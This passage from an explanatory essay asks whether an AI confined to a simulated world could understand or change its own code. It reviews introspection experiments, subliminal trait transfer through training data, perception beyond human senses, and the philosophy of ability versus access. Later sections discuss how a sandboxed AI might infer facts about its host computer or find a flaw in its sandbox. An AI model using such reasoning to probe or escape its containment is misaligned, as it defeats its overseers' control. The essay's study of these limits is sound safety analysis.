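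log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability that the model gives to producing the sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better and recorded how strongly it favored each answer. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

The choice of the other model matters because two models with similar training will have similar probabilities, so one model's answers will partly match the other's. Some of the models in this study differed only in the random numbers they started from. Song and colleagues found that the more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The models did well on the grammar itself,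 so the result was not simply due to confusion about the questions.

Binder and colleagues compared models from different companies, so part of Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behavior may have come from differences between the two models. But they also trained their models to predict themselves, and found little ability before that training. The two results are compatible, because models without this training may have no useful access to their own knowledge, and the training may create some for simple tasks. Comparing a model's self-predictions with those of a nearly identical model given the same training would help show how much of the advantage comes from access to its own knowledge.

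*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, argued for a stricter definition. Under this definition, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who reads a thermometer and reports a fever has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

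They applied this to temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. When told to write a crazy sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the true setting, and when told to write a factual one, they nearly always answered "low". The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

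This is good evidence that the models were guessing from the style of the text, but it doesn't show much about whether they can access their own activations. Software outside the network applies the temperature after the network finishes its calculation for each word, so the network can detect the setting only from the words already picked, which an outsider can read just as well.

### Noticing an inserted concept

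Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a method that gives the experimenter a known internal state to ask about. To find the pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v. During a later conversation, Lindsey changed the activations h at one layer of the network to

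h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt never mentioned bread. It told the model that a researcher might insert a thought and asked whether the model detected one.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before using the word for the concept, so it could not have discovered the concept by reading its own answer. Inserting concepts did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to say "yes" as the explanation.

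An inserted concept could affect the model's words without the model reporting it correctly. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey also warned that colorful details in the model's reports, such as a concept seeming "overly intense", may be invented.

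In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's answer, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the matching concept into the activations from before the answer, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional and might give a reason for it. So Claude used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, and changing them could give it a false memory of an intention.

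Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four conditions. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that state must influence the report internally, not through the model's earlier words. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not just produce a word that its activations make likely. Lindsey did not demonstrate this fourth condition directly, and most of the later disagreement is about it.

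### What later experiments found

Lindsey told the news site Transformer, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, that the ability to detect insertions "emerged without training". Nobody had trained Claude for the task, but Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that in open models the ability depends on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before a model had learned to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect insertions about as often when there were none as when there were some.

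They also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Some components in the later layers push the model toward answering "no" by default. Other components, shortly after the point of insertion, respond to unusual activations and suppress this default. Largely separate parts of the network are used to name the concept. In one test, the model detected 10.8% of insertions with no false alarms. When the team removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, the model detected 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Training a model to refuse requests, or to deny having thoughts, may therefore keep it from reporting some things it otherwise could.

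Other replications support detection more strongly than identification. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights could detect a change to its activations even though the researchers had stopped altering them before it answered. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is.

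Singh and colleagues questioned whether Lindsey's experiment showed even detection, since "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. Singh's team added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Claude's pattern in the original test, but they often classified these prompts as inserted thoughts. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not tell the two kinds of trial apart.

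Singh and colleagues compare this with a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The rule could be very reliable without involving any understanding of activations. They conclude that these tests can't establish that models can introspect, but they don't rule it out.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that the task can be easier than it looks. They showed the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the change was made at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was made six layers later. A simple statistical classifier that read the activations found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even before the network had been trained. The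 alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model that detects it may have little access to the rest of its workings.

Smaller models may not manage even this. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights, taking over 78,000 measurements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' answers scored about 0.5007 at separating altered runs from unaltered ones. Yet a classifier reading the activations detected the change with 75% to 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara tried it, so the information was there. A model trained to report such changes correctly sorted 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for an inserted pain state. The state changed a model's behavior, and training could teach the model to name it, but in almost every test, untrained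 models reported it no more often than in control trials.

These results disagree partly because the models and tasks differ. Lindsey and Macar used larger models than Ferrara did, and finding where a change happened is a different task from detecting whether there was one. It is also hard to say how today's best models would do. Outsiders can't alter the activations of closed models, so most replications used open ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and did best, but among the others, success did not closely follow capability.

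### Training models to explain themselves

Ferrara's results with a trained model suggest that training can supply the missing link between activations and words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with harder questions in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The model being trained had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another task, they gave a model a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B" and asked what it would answer without the hint.

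They used Qwen3 8B as the model to be explained, and compared its own explanations with those of a Llama model of the same size:

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations, exactly right | Removed hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model hardly ever predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although this happened in about half of the cases. So performing a computation was not enough for the model to be able to describe it. The model learned to do so through training, which worked better when the model was explaining itself.

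However, the advantage does not seem to be limited to models describing themselves. In a third task, models described features, which are patterns of activation that respond to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on the same ones. Less similar models mostly did worse, even when they were much larger. This fits what Song and colleagues found for grammar, that similarity to the model in question may matter more than being that model.

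The training also required answers from outside the models. Li and colleagues ran thousands of experiments on the networks and trained the models on the results. For the feature task, they also included the relevant activations in the model's input. The woodcutter could learn to explain itself in this way only if somebody with access to its network first measured what happened there.

### Using models to interpret networks

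Models can also do some of the measuring. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system built from two copies of a model. The first copy receives activations from the original model and describes them in ordinary text. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

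1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

which is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average and 1 if it reconstructs the activations perfectly. The systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The team had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The team edited the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into activations and added the difference to the model. About half the time, this changed the poem as intended. The descriptions also helped the team trace a fault in an early version of Claude, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. They suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user was not a native English speaker, which led the team to faulty training data. AI agents with access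 to such descriptions were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly.

But the descriptions sometimes contained false statements. If a text mentioned a dynasty, a description might name a king the text didn't mention. The team treated repeated themes as more trustworthy than details and checked important findings by other methods. A score of 0.8 applies to the activations at one layer, so it doesn't mean that anyone understands 80% of the model. A description of what a model is representing also may not explain how the weights produced that representation.

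Other figures suggest how incomplete the understanding is. Li and colleagues tested descriptions of features by having a model use them to predict where each feature would be active. For the reference descriptions, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was only about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. Macar and colleagues studied one ability, detecting an inserted concept, and found that the activity of 4,500 features accounted for about 62% of the differences in how often the model detected each concept. In its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which publishes much of this research, Anthropic introduces language models by writing that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

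The researchers behind these results had full access to the weights. If the studio gave the woodcutter its weights and the same tools, it would start with the same problem they have. It might have one advantage, since Li and colleagues found that a model needed fewer examples to learn to describe its own features than an unrelated model needed to learn to describe them. But none of these experiments gave a model its own weights and asked it to find a better design, so they don't show how much that advantage would help.

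### Thinking without perceiving neurons

Humans are in a similar position. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access. People can tell they are hungry without watching themselves eat, while others have to judge from their behavior or measurements. But people can't tell from feeling hungry which of their neurons are active, and they felt hungry and planned meals for thousands of years before anybody knew neurons existed.

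People's accounts of their own thinking are also less reliable than they seem. Ferrara and Singh et al. both cite psychological research in which people gave plausible but false explanations of their behavior. In some experiments, people failed to notice that a researcher had swapped the option they chose for another. Claude similarly accepted a word that Lindsey had put into its answer. An intelligent mind can be wrong about why it did something, so Claude's mistakes do not by themselves set it apart from people.

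Most of what people know about their brains comes from studying brains from the outside and reading about the results. A medical student can understand a good deal about her visual system without ever seeing it, because her brain is much like the ones in the textbook. A language model that has read about transformers is in much the same position, even if it now perceives only a simulated world.

An AI raised in one of Cannell's sealed worlds would have no such textbook. It might still introspect, because it would have activations in any world, and it might notice that one of its thoughts was out of place. But these experiments don't suggest that it could work out its weights from this, especially since many different networks can produce the same behavior. Step 4 is therefore close to true for that AI. For a model like SIMA 2, the part about inspecting weights still holds, but the part about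 understanding is too strong.

An AI may benefit from knowing something about itself even if it doesn't understand its weights. The woodcutter could learn from a diary of its failures that it often gets lost in fog. It could then keep to the road on foggy days or ask the studio for more practice in fog.

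## Whether an AI could perceive more than humans can

Step 4 of the argument, that an AI perceiving only simulated things cannot understand its code, depends on how much the AI perceives. An AI might perceive more than a woodcutter with roughly human eyes. It could pick up signals that people can't, such as infrared light, or register smaller differences in an ordinary signal. It could also infer more from the same data. These abilities don't always go together. A microphone can record bat calls without anyone learning anything from them, and two doctors can draw different conclusions from the same X-ray.

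### What eyes and ears leave out

People see light with wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometers, and young people hear sounds from about 20 to 20,000 hertz. Most people can tell a 1,000-hertz tone from one that is a few hertz higher, and in good light they notice a difference in brightness of about 1%. Instruments exceeded all of these limits long before anyone connected them to an AI. An AI can therefore perceive more than humans can if its makers give it such instruments.

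The eye also discards much of the information in the light it receives, because its three kinds of color receptor reduce the spectrum at each point to three numbers. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, cites research finding that natural surfaces vary in roughly five to seven independent ways. If five numbers describe a surface and the eye measures three combinations of them, the surface can still change in two independent ways without looking any different. A camera with three color channels misses similar changes, and no AI can recover a difference that the camera never recorded. However, three channels are just enough to correct for changes in natural light, which varies in about three ways, so that a leaf looks the same green at noon and at sunset.

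### What networks found in medical images

An AI can sometimes perceive more than humans do without a better sensor. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on ordinary photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the networks would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for decades without knowing that a patient's sex could be predicted from them.

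The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 for always guessing the average age. They did much worse on body mass index, where their average error was 3.29, compared with 3.62 for guessing the average. The photographs contained a lot of information about some traits and very little about others.

In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Replications followed, though with lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that doctors trained without writing any code. It was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same collection, but 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. When the center of the retina was diseased, its accuracy was 69.4%.

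People missed what these networks detected partly because nobody had taught them what to look for. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, note that they had already distinguished the sexes using known features of fundus photographs. In the same year, Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied a network's choices and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Five held up on new data, including longer blood vessels in men. The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing and did significantly better afterwards.

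*Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports something similar with breast X-rays. Some people with no medical training learned to sense abnormalities just from feedback on their answers, though others did not. In these cases, the signal was already reaching the human eye before people learned to use it.

A 2022 study by Judy Gichoya and colleagues is better evidence of perception beyond human ability. Their networks identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone, which radiologists could not do. The networks still did well after the team filtered out so much detail that people could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. The team tested several explanations, such as body size and bone density, but none accounted for the result. Because nobody can describe what the networks detect, doctors can't easily learn to see it.

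AI models have also failed at visual tasks that most people find trivial. In 2024, the best model on BLINK, a set of simple visual puzzles such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, scored about 51%, while people scored about 96%. On BabyVision, a test of basic skills such as following a line through a tangle, released in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% and adults averaged 94.1%. That model dates from November 2025, so its score is weak evidence about the best models now. But the results show how uneven machine perception can be. A network that can tell a person's sex from an image of their retina has learned one task from a very large number of labeled examples, which doesn't make its perception better in general.

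### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that language models can pick up traits from data in which people see no sign of them, an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a properly formatted list. A "student" copy of the original model trains on the remaining lists without the instruction, and afterwards it often names owls as its favorite animal.

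Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and found that the size of the effect varied widely. One Qwen student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. But some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher loved, and another model, Ministral, hardly changed. The signal was also hard to detect with simple methods. A basic statistical classifier scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, at separating a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

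People and models that read the data do little better. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a broader class of such effects, in which neither human readers nor model judges can find more than a slight trace of the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models that process images, through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers.

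A short calculation helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change d to those weights gives the teacher its love of owls. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

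s = ηJᵀJd

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η|Jd|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the teacher's direction. The calculation applies only to small changes and shared starting weights.

Shared starting weights help a great deal but are not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student trained on ordinary numbers. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same small model, and in 19% when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. Among these runs, the median gain in preference was 35.3 percentage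 points for the same model and 0.8 for the different ones.

Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched only those frequencies, and in the Pythia models these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A person with a table of frequencies could in principle have found this part of the signal, but could not have known that it had anything to do with elephants.

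Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile and comes from LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around a question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues did get a preference to transfer while training all of a model's weights, so "artifact" is too strong, but the effect is unreliable.

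It is also doubtful that the student perceives anything. A training program changes its weights, and the student need not notice a pattern in the numbers or know where its love of owls came from. The studio uses the woodcutter's diary as training data, so an entry about fog could strengthen some unrelated habit in the next version of the woodcutter, and neither the studio nor the woodcutter would find that habit by reading the entry. But this doesn't let the woodcutter look at its weights or choose how to change them.

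### A circuit that became a radio

A system can even acquire a sensor that nobody designed. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. A computer controlled a board of switches that could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. It tested each arrangement on the real board, combined the best ones, made some random changes, and repeated the process. The score rewarded a strong signal as well as the right frequency, because arrangements that oscillated were very unlikely to appear by chance.

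Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well by amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory instead of oscillating steadily. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the waves were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Nobody had asked for a radio receiver or supplied parts for one, but the circuits used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

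Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and others worked only while an oscilloscope was connected. When the researchers simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real ones, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

A simulated transistor responds only to the influences its programmers put into the simulation. If they left out radio waves, no arrangement of simulated parts can receive them. Bird and Layzell concluded that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor, because the programmers have to decide in advance how the sensors and the environment can interact.

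This seems too strong for a world like the Game of Life, where the rule involves only cells and their neighbors. A pattern there could come to detect a moving shape that no programmer had thought of, but it could not detect a PC standing next to the host, because the PC has no part in the rule. The woodcutter's network is in the same position. It runs on real chips, but digital chips read a voltage as the same 0 or 1 whether it is slightly high or slightly low, so a nearby PC makes no difference to the network's calculations unless there is a fault. The evolved circuits could become radios because nobody had forced their transistors to ignore such small effects.

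### A sense for code

Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI a sense that people don't have at all. People see the edge of a table without reasoning about individual points of light, but a programmer usually has to read a program line by line and work out what it does. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could have a built-in sense for code, comparable to vision. His test was whether it would perceive two programs like these as the same thing seen from different angles:

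```
def fib_a(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib_a(n - 1) + fib_a(n - 2)

def fib_b(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

One program can calculate the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, by calling itself, while another can calculate them by repeating a simple loop. A person recognizes a chess pawn after someone tilts it, even though the light falls on different receptors. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to recognize an algorithm as effortlessly.

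Yudkowsky had described how this might work in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), an email to a discussion list. He wrote that an AI with a "codic cortex" would see all of a program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. A missing safety check would stand out to it as an edge does to the eye. One way to achieve this would be to run each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to give the AI an overall impression of what the line does. The cortex would only perceive code, and other parts of the mind would form concepts and write programs.

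The forum post *Sensory modality for code* tries to work out how a sense for code might function by comparing it to the vision system of a robot that plays soccer. The robot's vision system turns millions of pixels into a few positions and directions, and discards details such as the texture of the other robots. A sense for code might replace groups of instructions with labeled boxes, then replace groups of boxes with larger ones. The author got stuck on how a program could label what a piece of code does while ignoring how it is written.

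It isn't clear how much the sense should ignore. The first program above makes about 2.7 million calls to itself to calculate the 30th Fibonacci number, while the second goes around its loop 30 times. An AI that saw them as the same piece of code would miss the difference that matters most for making itself faster. Rice's theorem also implies that no sense could correctly recognize what every possible program computes, although Yudkowsky didn't ask for this. He thought a sense that worked equally well on all possible code would probably be extracting the wrong information, since human vision also works well only on the kinds of scene people actually encounter.

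Today's code models resemble the proposal in that they can process a whole program at once and learn their own features from examples. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for many kinds of programming mistake in several languages, but not for spelling mistakes in English text. This is fairly close to a bug that stands out like an edge. But a language model receives a program as text, so renaming a variable changes the model's input even though the program does the same thing. To find out how the code behaves on a thousand inputs, the model usually has to run a test and read the results, as a programmer does.

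The models' skill at programming doesn't settle whether they have such a sense. Yudkowsky pointed out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had no special sense for chess, only an ordinary visual system and very powerful concepts. Practice can evidently make up for a missing sense. Even a perfect sense for code would help only where there is code to perceive. A language-model agent whose scaffold is in its sandbox could use it, but the woodcutter couldn't until someone in the village built a computer. It might not help much with weights either, because a list of billions of numbers has little of the structure that makes source code readable.

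### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* argues that a clever enough mind could learn a great deal from very little data. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second, and after about a month and a half people have a grid of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. They have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives. They work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and gradually discover much of the physics of that space. Eventually they understand the senders well enough to trick them.

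Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He said the superintelligence might not rank the theory as its leading hypothesis but would be actively considering it.

Three frames of a million pixels each, at 24 bits per pixel, hold at most 72 million bits. They actually contain less information than that, because neighboring pixels are usually similar and much of each frame repeats the previous one. Yudkowsky noted that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At that rate, 20 ideal bits could pick out one theory from a million. So three frames would be more than enough to identify the right theory of gravity if their bits helped distinguish it from the alternatives.

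Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimeter. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5.4 millimeters by the second and 21.8 by the third. That is enough to estimate its acceleration. One theory might hold that the acceleration is constant. Newton's law implies that it increases very slightly as the apple gets closer to the center of the Earth, but by the third frame this adds only about 0.000000025 millimeters to the fall, which is less than the width of an atom. Both theories therefore predict the same 72 million bits. For two theories A and B, probability theory gives

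P(A | frames) / P(B | frames) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(frames | A) / P(frames | B)]

If both theories predict the same frames, the last factor is 1, so the frames don't change the odds. A superintelligence can then choose between the theories only by what it believed beforehand, for example by preferring the simpler one.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal made a similar objection in *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023). The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Either would explain a falling apple without an enormous unseen planet. Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they don't visibly move toward each other.

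titotal calculated the force between two 100-gram apples half a meter apart as about 2 trillionths of a newton, and gave the acceleration as the same number. This is a slip, because dividing by a mass of 0.1 kilograms makes the acceleration ten times larger. With a more exact value for the force, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometers in ten seconds, which is only about a millionth of the width of the millimeter pixels above. A gentle breeze would push on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish could measure such a weak force in the 18th century only because he had built special equipment, including heavy lead balls and a cage to keep out the wind.

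titotal also played a trick on readers. The pictures of an apple and some grass in the post were computer-generated, and the software that made them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who thought they could derive relativity from those pictures would have been deriving it from an artist's work.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, while titotal argued that it would have no good reason to believe it, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky's passage could be read as a weaker claim. A mind that lists every simple theory will include the right one. But titotal is correct about belief, which is what matters for an AI that wants to use what it has learned. Yudkowsky's own story supports this. More intelligence helps its scientists find theories, but after years of work on the first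 grid they still have two leading ones, and they need new data from a second grid to choose between them.

### What better perception adds in a closed world

Information theory has a general form of this limit. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. Let X be some fact about the host, Y everything the AI has ever received, and Z whatever the AI concludes. If X can affect Z only through Y, the data-processing inequality states that

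I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

No amount of thinking can add information about the host that the AI's data doesn't contain.

For example, suppose the studio tosses a coin to decide which of two computers will run the village. If the village is identical either way, I(X; Y) is 0, and even a superintelligence can only guess which computer it is. Now suppose a small bug makes the sunset slightly redder or bluer, and the tint matches the coin toss 90% of the time. The AI's data then contains about 0.53 bits of information about the coin, so better perception can help. A woodcutter that can see the tint and knows what it means will be right 90% of the time, while one with human eyes might still be guessing.

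The inequality has two limits that matter for the six steps. First, Y has to include the AI's training data as well as what it sees in the village. SIMA 2, for example, can draw on a lot of information about computers that never appeared in any game. Second, the inequality doesn't apply in this form to the AI's own weights, because they produce its conclusions directly and can affect Z without first appearing in Y. That leaves room for introspection, though the experiments have found little of it so far.

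An AI with finer perception than a human's might also learn something about the host from ordinary features of its world. Many games store positions as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven significant digits. A kilometer from the center of such a village, a log can move only in steps of about 0.06 millimeters, which no human player would notice. An AI that could measure positions that finely might work out how the game stores its numbers. It would still learn nothing about its weights, because the game would store positions the same way whatever network controlled the woodcutter.

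Better sensors also reach a limit sooner in a simulation than in reality. An infrared eye is useless in the village unless the game calculates infrared light, and a microscope shows only the detail that the artists or the program supplied. At most, a sensor could give the woodcutter the complete state of the village. Yudkowsky suggested giving an early AI this kind of access, with senses that read the data structures of its small world directly. SIMA 2 has much less, since it sees only video frames. But if the woodcutter runs separately from the game, even complete access to the village would not reveal its weights, because they are not part of the village's state.

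The same improvement could make a large difference for an embedded AI. If engineers built the woodcutter's network out of cells in the Game of Life, an eye that could distinguish single cells would let the woodcutter see its own network. It would then have the same problem as researchers today, who can see every part of a network but still have to work out how it works.

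## Whether a sandbox limits access or ability

The general reply to the six-step argument is that a sandbox limits what an AI can reach but leaves its abilities unchanged. If the studio takes away the woodcutter's axe, for example, the woodcutter still knows how to use one. How far this is true depends mainly on what the sandbox withholds and whether the AI had already learned what it needed before it was put there.

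### A pianist without a piano

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she stands at the service line with a racket and a ball, because nothing is in her way. When she is miles from any court and has no racket, she loses the specific ability but keeps the general one.

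Suppose a concert pianist and someone who has never touched a piano are locked in a room without one. Neither can play there, so a guard watching them couldn't tell which was the pianist. If the guard brought in a piano, the difference would quickly be obvious. Similarly, an AI with no access to its code might or might not be able to understand or change that code if it were given access.

The reply is therefore consistent with step 3, that the AI cannot change its code, if "cannot" refers to specific ability. It is an objection to the further conclusion that the AI is not the kind of system that could improve itself, and would be no more able to do so on a different machine. A defender who meant only specific ability can accept all of this, but their conclusion then holds only until the AI is given access to its code.

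An ability can also be general in the sense that it works in a wide range of circumstances. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, distinguishes this from the sense in which people keep an ability when they have no opportunity to use it. A tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court in still air keeps that ability at home in bed, though the ability is narrow. Similarly, an agent might be able to improve its scaffold for one set of programming exercises and for nothing else. A sandbox could leave that ability intact, but the ability would still be of little use elsewhere.

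### Packed glass

Fragility raises a similar problem. The simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. A glass packed in styrofoam is a counterexample, since it wouldn't break but still seems fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's disposition. A sandbox looks a lot like packing, because the AI's weights are the same inside it as outside.

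Choi and Gundersen reject this description. They hold that the packed glass lacks the disposition to break when struck, and has only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. They could likewise say that a sandboxed AI lacks the ability to edit its code, and has only the ability to edit it outside the sandbox. Both sides expect the same events in each situation, so their disagreement makes little difference to someone deciding whether to open the sandbox.

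David Lewis thought that a thing's dispositions depend only on its internal properties, which suggests it is more useful to ask what an exact duplicate would do without the packing. The studio can carry out this thought experiment by copying the woodcutter's weights to another computer and watching what it does.

Unlike packing, some restrictions remove an ability instead of masking it. One philosophical example is a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The studio's software would do the same if it swapped in weaker weights whenever the woodcutter began to study its own code. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live just before anything touches it, so that the wire passes a test it should have failed.

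Randolph Clarke has objected to treating abilities like fragility. He argues that if something would stop me from acting, and I have no say over it, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to act, whatever capacity I have. The objection is fair, and this sense of inability is the one that matters to somebody guarding a sandbox. But unlike a glass, which can't remove its own packing, a capable enough AI might find a flaw in its sandbox. Its inability in Clarke's sense would last only until it found the flaw.

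### Being able to improve one's own code

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted an old account of human ability. Roughly, a model is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". So a model can improve its own code if it would reliably produce a better version when it tried to.

Ability requires reliability, so a single success or failure doesn't settle whether someone has it. A good golfer can miss an easy putt, and a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime. Anthony Kenny gave the example of a person with a pack of cards who can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, an AI that alters its weights at random can produce a version that is either better or not, but can't produce a better one on request.

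By this standard, two models can have the same access but different abilities. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna both had full access to their scaffolds, but only Sol improved its own. Under that procedure, Luna lacked the ability to improve its scaffold, despite having access to it. Whether any model could improve its own weights is still an open question.

Defining ability by what would happen if someone tried is harder to apply when something keeps them from trying. Keith Lehrer imagined a person with such a strong aversion to red sweets that they could never choose to take one, though they would succeed if they did choose. He concluded that this person is unable to take one, which counts against the definition. A model that developers have trained to refuse to change its own code is similar. For safety purposes, it still seems wiser to say that the model is able to change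 its code, because a different prompt or a little more training might get it to try.

A woodcutter raised in a world without computers can't try to understand or change its own code, because it doesn't know it has any. Testers would first have to teach it what code is, and the lessons might give it part of the ability they were testing for. If it then passed the test, they would have learned that it could acquire the ability, not that it had the ability before the lessons.

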